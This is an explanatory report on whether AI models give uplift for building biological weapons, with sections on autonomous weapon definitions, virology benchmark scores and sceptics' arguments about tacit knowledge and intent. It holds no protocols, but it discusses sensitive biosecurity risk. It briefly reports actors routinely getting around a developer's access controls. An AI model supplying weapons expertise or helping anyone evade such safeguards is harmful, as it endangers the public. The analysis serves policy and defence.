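# Whether AI could help build biological or autonomous weapons, and how public awareness compares with expert concern

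## Biological weapons, autonomous weapons and the meaning of uplift

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no further human action once a person has switched them on. Governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and researchers disagree about how much danger AI adds to both kinds of weapon. The debate over biological weapons is about whether AI could help more people make them, or help skilled people make more dangerous ones. In an autonomous weapon, AI can find and choose the target itself. Opinion surveys give some evidence on whether the public sees these dangers as specialists do.

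### Biological weapons and the treaty that bans them

In *What are Biological Weapons?*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) describes a biological weapon as having two parts, a weaponised agent and a delivery mechanism. An organism in a flask is therefore not yet a weapon. People outside armies could also use biological weapons, and UNODA lists political assassination, infecting livestock or crops, and spreading fear among the public as possible uses.

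The Biological Weapons Convention, the main law on the subject, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has 189 member states and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Convention also forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer them, or to help anyone else get them. Article IV requires each state to prevent anyone on its territory, including private groups and individuals, from doing any of these things.

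The Convention's ban depends on purpose, not on a list of forbidden organisms. *Biological Agents*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), calls this rule the "general purpose criterion". A laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The ban therefore covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, including any that a computer might help to design. Basing the ban on purpose also makes violations hard to spot, because much of the equipment and skill is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

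The Convention has no inspections, declarations or other verification procedures by which members could check on one another. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, notes that the Soviet Union violated the treaty. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss some cheaters and would put American biodefence programmes and industry at risk.

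On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told member states that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A working group has spent four years on proposals for a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August session. As the last session opened, delegates were still discussing a "path" towards stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even strong inspections might reveal little about small private groups, which are the subject of many fears about AI.

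### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where (ICRC, 2026).

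An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI. A landmine fits the definition because the victim's weight sets it off and no person chooses the victim. Some automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles also fit, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in following a target a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human who then decides whether to attack. Much of the AI that armed forces use for targeting is decision support, and in practice it differs less from an autonomous weapon than the definition suggests if the human approves whatever the software proposes.

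States dispute the details of the definition in treaty talks, but the working draft is close to the ICRC's wording. *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The weapon still qualifies if a human sets the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group understood this to cover systems that pick particular objects within a class of targets that people specify.

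### Where AI enters

AI may advise the person who makes a biological weapon, or design part of it, but the finished weapon contains organisms or toxins and no software. Two kinds of AI system matter here. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks as an agent. A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other molecules. AlphaFold, the best-known relative of these tools, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Its predictions help people develop vaccines and drugs, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) cites AlphaFold as an example of the dual-use problem.

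Both kinds of system produce information, which somebody still has to turn into a living organism or a working toxin. Biologists call work on a computer "in silico" and work with cells, chemicals and samples "wet lab" work. Success in silico does not guarantee success in the wet lab, partly because lab work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

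In an autonomous weapon AI is a component. The software runs during the attack, and if it mistakes a bus for a military truck, the weapon hits the bus. Analysts can study such a weapon much as they would study any other machine, by testing how reliably it performs and asking who can intervene. With biological weapons they have to estimate something less direct, namely how much better a person would do with AI than without it. (The same comparison applies to a person who uses an LLM to write software for a drone, but there the help in building is only part of what AI contributes.)

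### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the gain in what a person can achieve with AI, compared with the same person using only other resources such as the internet. It differs from absolute capability, which is what the model can do by itself. For example, a model's score of 90 per cent on a set of hard biology questions measures its absolute capability. If beginners complete a task 50 per cent of the time with a search engine and 55 per cent of the time with the model, the uplift is five percentage points. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI. A few teams have run such trials in real laboratories.

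An uplift figure applies to a particular model, task and kind of user. An expert may gain little from an LLM on routine work, because they already know much of what it can explain, but may gain a lot on a problem at the edge of the field. A beginner has more to learn but may not notice when an answer is wrong. The figures also become outdated quickly. At the June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington that informed the Federation of American Scientists report, one participant observed that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. The report warns against overconfidence in both directions, because answers that look good may not translate into real ability and today's obstacles may not last.

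Marginal risk applies the same idea to danger. It is the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing tools. Its size depends on the baseline, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about marginal risk. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, one more adds almost no risk. But if evaluators compare each new model only with the previous one, they can miss a large increase that builds up over ten small steps. Comparing every model with the pre-LLM internet avoids this problem, but doesn't isolate the effect of releasing one particular model.

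### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

According to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, biosecurity specialists at first sorted the risks from AI into two groups. LLMs would "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, so that more people could attempt an attack. Biological AI models would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design more dangerous organisms. The distinction matters for policy because measures that keep beginners away from harmful advice may do little about a state laboratory with its own staff and software.

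The division is now less clear. Righetti and colleagues point to LLM agents that can operate biological models for a user. Such an agent raises the floor by letting a less experienced person use a tool that once required specialist training, and it raises the ceiling by letting an expert generate and test far more designs. The size of both effects is uncertain, partly because some biological models may depend more on scarce data than on programming skill.

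### Why the stages multiply

Public policy reports commonly break a biological attack into stages. Someone must form the intent, plan the attack, acquire materials, produce the agent and release it. If every stage has to succeed, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

The table below shows the arithmetic for a group that already has the intent. All the numbers are invented.

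| Case | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Release | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 20% | 1% | 20% | 4 in 100,000 |
| AI helps greatly with planning only | 90% | 20% | 1% | 20% | 36 in 100,000 |
| AI doubles the chance at every stage | 20% | 40% | 2% | 40% | 64 in 100,000 |

In the second row, AI turns poor planners into excellent ones, but the group still fails more than 99.9 per cent of the time because production remains hard. Even perfect planning, acquisition and release together could not raise the overall chance of success above 1 per cent. A model's skill at drafting plans is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the danger of an attack.

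The same row can support a more worried reading. The overall chance has risen ninefold, as much as the chance at the planning stage. Whether 36 in 100,000 is small depends on how many groups try and how much harm a success would do. With 100 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from one in 250 years to about one in 28 years. In the third row, doubling the chance at each of four stages multiplies the overall chance by 16, so modest help at every stage can raise it more than great help at one stage.

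Multiplying the average chance of success at each stage can understate the overall chance. Suppose one group in a hundred is expert and has a 50 per cent chance at each of two stages, while the other ninety-nine have no chance at either. The average chance is 0.5 per cent per stage, and multiplying those averages gives 0.0025 per cent. The true average chance of completing both stages is 0.25 per cent, a hundred times higher, because the same group is good at both. Estimates therefore need to treat experts and beginners separately.

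*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics that a lone attacker or very small group might cause. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the effect of being caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti then asks what would change if future AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards in place.

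Estimates of laboratory skill show why the debate gives so much weight to beginners. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology and supposes that AI would raise the share of them able to make a virus from 20 to 40 per cent, which adds 30,000 people. Among some 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the share would rise from 1 to 11 per cent, a smaller gain in percentage points but one that adds two million people.

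Most of the newly able people would never try, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to do so than the trained biologists. This is partly why the yearly risk grows less than the number of capable people. It rises from 0.15 per cent without such AI to about 1 per cent with it, so the marginal risk is roughly 0.85 percentage points. These figures are judgements about a hypothetical system, and the uncertainty is wide. Righetti's 90 per cent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without such AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it.

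## The case that AI makes biological weapons easier to build

People who worry about AI and biological weapons usually argue that few people have ever had the expertise to make such a weapon, and that this shortage has protected everyone else. They say AI models now supply much of that expertise, so more people could try. Because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people, they think even a small rise in the yearly chance of an attack is worth a lot of effort to prevent. There is plenty of evidence about what knowledge the models contain, but much less about who would use it to do harm.

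### Expertise as a barrier

Until recently, high barriers to entry limited who could get access to dangerous pathogens and begin to learn the tacit skills for handling them. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, those barriers kept the number of capable people small and the chance of misuse low. Anthropic's September 2026 safety documentation for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model similarly describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons.

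Anthropic's statement concerns only new weapons and well-funded teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A beginner trying to make a known weapon might fail for different reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that some experts see equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices.

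*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening", partly because the rules for DNA suppliers do not cover the whole private market. Even if those bottlenecks were not weakening, expertise could still matter, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

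### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The best-known evidence that models have acquired scarce expertise comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention research organisation, built it to measure troubleshooting because laboratory workers often learn that skill from colleagues rather than textbooks. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

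SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team wrote the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing the other's identity, and SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 contain an image. The test covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

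To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions only in the areas where they said they were expert. They averaged 22.1 per cent. Strict scoring helps explain why specialists scored so low. Test-takers must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, and they get no credit for a partly correct answer.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a question has six statements and a person's errors are independent of one another. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78 per cent of the time will get the whole question right about 22.5 per cent of the time. Someone who judges each correctly 90 per cent of the time will get 53 per cent. A model can therefore more than double an expert's score by being moderately more reliable on each statement. (Strict scoring is not unreasonable, since one wrong step can ruin an experiment.)

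The answer key also affects the comparison, because each answer is what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. It thinks models are good at this because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. A virologist answering alone is therefore easier for a model to outscore than a laboratory team whose members can consult each other.

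### How the scores have risen

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions matched to their specialities. That result is still widely quoted, but newer models have scored higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 also did so when it tested the model before its release in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's next flagship model a slightly higher score than GPT-5.5.

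| Test-taker | When tested | VCT score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own specialities | by early 2025 | 22.1% (average) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | by early 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | by early 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | by early 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (pre-release) | mid-2026 | about 54% | all |

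Results on other tests are similar. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60 per cent on SecureBio's test of standard molecular biology methods and 68 per cent on World-Class Bio, which requires free-form answers about topics that only a handful of specialists know. SecureBio reports that the model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. But such comparisons can rest on very few answers per person. One specialist outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio but had answered only two questions.

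Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, now achieve high scores too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, compares 13 models, including leading open-weight ones. On the text-only part of a revised VCT, GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4 per cent and Reflection's own Beam scored 52 per cent, while experts scored 21.1 per cent. On a companion test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially suited to misuse, all 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, and 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert.

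These figures are not fully comparable with SecureBio's, because Reflection used 107 questions without images from a revised set of 279. Such problems are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three companies' model reports and found that all included some variant of the VCT but differed in the details they gave. A gap of two or three points between scores in different reports may not reflect a real difference between the models.

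Comparing models with experts is also becoming less useful. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that they can't measure much further improvement. Even a score of 54 per cent may leave less room for improvement than it suggests, because some of the answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the answer key. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it is no longer obvious who should settle such disagreements.

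### What written answers can and cannot show

The VCT results are strong evidence against the older, reassuring belief that a system trained on text cannot acquire practical laboratory knowledge. At least some of the knowledge virologists regarded as tacit can be recovered from papers, forums and patents. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds benchmarks easier to interpret than companies' other tests, because readers can usually inspect example questions.

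As the *Beam Model Technical Report* states, a good score doesn't show that a model would help someone do harm, that the work would succeed in a laboratory, or that a person would perform better with the model's advice. SecureBio adds that the VCT doesn't measure hazard as such, because virologists use the same methods every day for beneficial research.

An expert wrote each VCT question and included the facts that a colleague would need, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment has to notice which facts are relevant and describe them properly. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a learner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which people are most likely to fail without experienced help.

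That answer is plausible for a patient learner, but it assumes that the learner can tell good advice from bad. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5 and were impressed by its reasoning. The model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study nobody had yet published. It also misread some papers, and in one case it kept defending a false conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error (SecureBio), which a beginner might never have noticed.

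In Reflection's own small trial, 17 of 20 people without scientific training scored zero on a written virology plan despite having five hours with Beam or Kimi K3. Both models score above 50 per cent on the text-only VCT, so users can perform far worse than a model's knowledge would suggest.

In some newer tests, models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. SecureBio had GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the rebuilt tools recovered 82 per cent of the originals' performance on average. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models do best on well-documented tasks that centre on writing code, and are closer to the level of human experts on tasks that need biological creativity. These tasks are still done on a computer, but they require more than recalling facts.

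To judge AI expertise more directly, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The shortcomings Anthropic lists are weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

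The model looked more useful in a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan protection against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise can't show how much the model added.

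On this evidence, models supply a good deal of expertise, mostly to people who already know enough to ask good questions and check the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks, but that "substantial uncertainty" remains about the effect on real risk. This is partly because studying actual weapons work could breach the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks. Most evaluations also examine one tool at a time, while a real user could combine several, so the report leaves open whether current tests overstate or understate the danger.

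### The number of potential attackers

AI Frontiers argues that AI may turn amateurs into capable attackers if it spreads expertise, and the Belfer Center calls lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than a hundred national security experts. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as easier entry for less-skilled actors and states. The survey shows that the worry is widespread among security specialists, but it is not independent evidence of the risk, since many respondents have probably read about the same benchmarks.

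The argument rests on multiplying the number of people able to make a weapon by the share of them who would try. In Righetti's model, described earlier, AI coaching enables about two million more people to produce a virus. Even if only a tiny share of them tried to make a weapon, that might be too many.

Sceptics reply that very few people intend to kill on a huge scale and also have the patience to work through repeated failure and the money to pay for the work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person in 100,000 has the intent, one in 100 of those has the patience, and one in ten of those has the money and a place to work. Then one person in 100 million meets every condition, and the expected number of attackers among two million newly capable people is 0.02.

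If an AI system could coach any of the world's roughly five billion adults through the whole process, the same fraction would instead leave about 50 attackers. The sceptics' reply is therefore much stronger against models that help only people with science degrees than against a future system that could teach anyone. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, so it assumes as a precaution that the model can.

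The calculation also treats skill and intent as unrelated, which they may not be. Years of training while observed by colleagues could screen out some dangerous people, and AI would let them skip that training. Righetti instead assumes that people whom AI makes capable are less likely to attack than trained biologists are. Biological attacks have been too rare to show which assumption is right.

Actual misuse cases so far give little support to the argument that AI helps amateurs build biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that over about nine months it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, trained researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances pathogens to study them. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic took the cases as evidence that "state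 actors of concern" are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls, but not as signs of an imminent attack.

Access to a capable model is becoming less of an obstacle for anyone who wants to build a biological weapon. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI classes GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applies safeguards to it, but a company cannot withdraw or monitor an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Reflection judged the contribution of its open-weight model, Beam, to the risk "immaterial", partly because comparable models were already available. Developers of the other open-weight models in its comparison could make much the same argument, but together the releases have made expert-level answers available to anyone.

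### How much harm one success could do

Most weapons do damage roughly in proportion to how many an attacker can make, but a contagious organism reproduces. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The Belfer Center notes that the virus behind COVID-19 had reached nearly every country by March 2020, and it regards AI-assisted pathogen design as the threat with the gravest potential consequences in the long term. The experts in the Institute for Security and Technology survey also worried most about biological threats that could cause a pandemic, and less about chemical attacks.

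Some evidence suggests that AI can help with design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. Designs from such models often fail, so someone has to test them in a laboratory to find the ones that work.

A successful attack need not cause mass death. Many harmful agents do not spread from person to person, and an outbreak of one that does may die out or be contained by public health measures. Counting every completed weapon as a pandemic would therefore greatly exaggerate the expected harm. But the possibility of a pandemic still accounts for most of that harm, because one very large outbreak could kill more people than many small attacks combined.

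### Why a small rise in probability could matter

The last step is to multiply the added probability of an epidemic by the number of people it would kill. In Righetti's model, the annual probability rises by about 0.85 percentage points. If the resulting epidemic killed ten million people, a figure chosen only for illustration, that increase would mean an average of 85,000 additional deaths a year. If the true increase were a tenth as large, the average would still be 8,500. But if a typical epidemic killed 10,000 people, the full increase would add an average of only 85 deaths a year.

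AI companies have acted on a version of this reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Waiting for proof that a model would help makes little sense, because that proof might be an attack.

This reasoning is weak because it can justify almost any precaution. A guessed probability multiplied by a large enough guessed death toll will outweigh the downsides of most precautions. The reasoning also leaves out the lives that the same technology may save. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A model that refuses to discuss virology is therefore of no use to vaccine developers either. The *International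 AI Safety Report 2026* counts AI-assisted vaccine development and pathogen detection among the likely defences.

The calculation therefore supports narrow limits better than broad ones. SecureBio proposes that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most likely to help someone cause mass harm, while legitimate researchers and institutions keep access to it. Such a limit would barely hinder most biologists, and it would be worth having even if the added risk were well below Righetti's estimate.

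## The case that know-how, materials and intent still limit biological weapons

Sceptics mostly accept that AI models can provide a lot of information about virology, but they doubt that a lack of information was ever the main obstacle to making biological weapons. They think a weapon also takes practised skill, a team that works well together, suitable materials and a lot of testing, and that very few of the people who want to kill on a large scale have had all of these. If they are right, even a model that outscores every expert on a written test removes only a minor obstacle.

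### Why written instructions are not enough

The American scholars Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed much of this argument from the history of the Soviet weapons programme. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Making one also required tacit knowledge that the weapons scientists had built up over years of work.

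In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute sent a weapon it had designed to a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received samples and extensive protocols, but its staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions took three more years. The whole effort took five years, and the result still differed from the original.

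Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts of AI define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some tacit knowledge is personal, and people may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and ways of dividing work also affect whether people learn from one another. A chatbot could supply many of the tips, but it can't give a new team the experience of working together.

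Models' high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test weaken the part of this case about troubleshooting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner needs skill to follow even flawless advice, and an expert still has to check it in the laboratory. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* similarly stresses the muscle and sense memory that people acquire from hands-on teaching.

Experts can forget how much they know. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy. She asked him to go through the work step by step, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain. By the end he had changed his mind, and American veterans did the same. The story is a good reason to distrust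 quick estimates of how easy the work is, though asking about every stage is also likely to bring up more obstacles.

### Production, materials and secrecy

The stages between obtaining an organism and releasing it need different skills, and a mistake at one stage can ruin the work done at another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the American and Soviet programmes both sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve. Switching to another organism may not help, because much of the expertise is specific to a single organism. She told Hear This Idea that groups that switch after a failure are in effect starting again.

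Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop because people in a covert programme can't freely ask colleagues for help, and managers who fear detection often keep their staff apart. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore argues that inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would be useful even if they never caught anyone. The threat of inspection has led past programmes to halt work, move equipment and destroy stocks. An AI adviser could make secrecy less of a hindrance by reducing the need to consult other people, but it could not prevent those interruptions.

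Sceptics disagree about how much materials matter. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, so officials watch for those materials. Most biology equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that officials wrongly inferred from this that biological weapons are easy to make, and have repeated the claim since the 1980s. She sees knowledge as the main barrier, and thinks export controls help mostly by forcing covert programmes to combine poorly matched equipment, which takes even more knowledge.

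Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. That protection depends on suppliers being careful about whom they serve, whereas a shortage of skill would remain even if some suppliers were not.

George Mason University (2024), summarising the podcast interview, notes that new tools also "require new forms of expertise to solve the problems that they create". This argument is weaker now that LLM agents can run some biological software, although someone still has to judge whether the results make sense.

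### What the historical cases suggest

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. Its attempts to make biological weapons failed, but it did make a nerve agent, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Sceptics argue that if a rich organisation with its own scientists could not make a working biological weapon, an amateur with a chatbot has little chance.

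That inference depends on why Aum failed. If its members lacked practical skill or worked badly together, good written advice would have changed little. But if they made errors that an experienced colleague would have noticed, they might have caught them with a model's help. Aum's failure is good evidence that money and scientific degrees are not enough, but much weaker evidence about what a similar group could do with constant access to expert advice.

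Even well-resourced state programmes took years to learn how to make biological weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new centre called Vector with leading virologists who had never worked on weapons. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interview with Hear This Idea, they spent about five years learning to do so, even though weapons scientists from another institute trained them. The American programme had started without such teachers, and its veterans told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

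These timetables are weaker evidence of the minimum effort required. Both governments wanted reliable military weapons, and a group content with something cruder might need fewer people and less time. The difficulty also only delayed the Soviet scientists, who eventually succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded. That is a demanding standard, since it excludes Japan, whose army killed many people in China with biological weapons during the Second World War.

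The anthrax letters of 2001 are harder to fit into the sceptical case. The letters, posted to American journalists and politicians, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US government biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he carried out the attack without a team.

But Ivins already had the training, equipment and access that an outsider would have to acquire. The letters therefore suggest that a skilled insider is dangerous, but they are little evidence of what a beginner could do. They also killed few people for an attack by a leading specialist. By comparison, a gunman with no scientific training killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

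### Why so few cases prove little

Suppose that ten groups have seriously tried to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon and all have failed. (The number is invented, and nobody knows the true one, because failed attempts can stay secret.) If each attempt had a 25 per cent chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen only about 6 per cent of the time, so the record would be good evidence that the true chance is lower. If each had a 10 per cent chance, ten failures would happen about 35 per cent of the time, so the record would be quite consistent with a risk that most people would find alarming.

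The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Every case above happened before anyone could consult an LLM, so the record shows how hard the work was without one but can't be used to measure how much one would help.

Even if each group is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one will can be high. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes an expert who agrees that there are many barriers, but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people are now working on "these things". If 20 groups each had a 1 per cent chance of success a year, the chance that at least one would succeed within five years would be 63 per cent. If each had a 0.01 per cent chance, it would be 1 per cent. The historical record is too limited to show which figure is closer to the truth.

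Government assessments have also gone wrong. Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* examines, among other cases, the mobile weapons laboratories that American officials believed Iraq had before the 2003 invasion. According to Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk on the book, Vogel thinks analysts concentrate on written knowledge and overlook tacit knowledge. That habit would lead them to overestimate threats, though secrecy can lead them to underestimate threats, because a well-hidden programme never enters the record.

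### How many people want such a weapon

Most terrorists use methods they know will work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the American think tank CSIS. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole group to the police. Byman and Subrahmanian find that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in biological weapons that could kill on a large scale, and they expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent.

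*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) describes how American forces in Afghanistan found laboratories for research on chemical and biological agents after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harmouch argues that these discoveries showed al-Qaeda's interest was neither theoretical nor exaggerated. The group never carried out a biological attack, which supports the sceptics' argument about ability, but its interest in such weapons is an exception that counts against their argument about intent.

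Intent and ability are also connected. Terrorists may prefer guns partly because biological weapons are so difficult, so AI that made the work easier could interest more of them. CSIS describes terrorists as poor inventors but often "capable adopters" of technology that others have proved. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people with the motive rarely have the necessary expertise and resources, and that widespread access to AI could narrow this gap. Past lack of interest is therefore only a rough guide to what people would do with better tools.

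Law, fear of retaliation and widespread disgust at biological weapons restrain some governments more than any lack of knowledge or equipment. According to the 2026 US intelligence assessment, quoted by Axios, China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents. A 2025 Hoover Institution paper warns that the norms against such weapons could weaken, because several governments have used banned chemical weapons against dissidents without lasting consequences.

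### Sceptics and moderates in 2025 and 2026

Some of the firmest doubts come from scientists who use AI to design biological molecules. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a September 2026 essay by Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer. Wilke accepts that someone might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a concern for at least a few decades. Viruses generally face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread. Wilke argues that nobody has done the basic research needed to overcome it, and that AI could not do so without long and expensive experiments.

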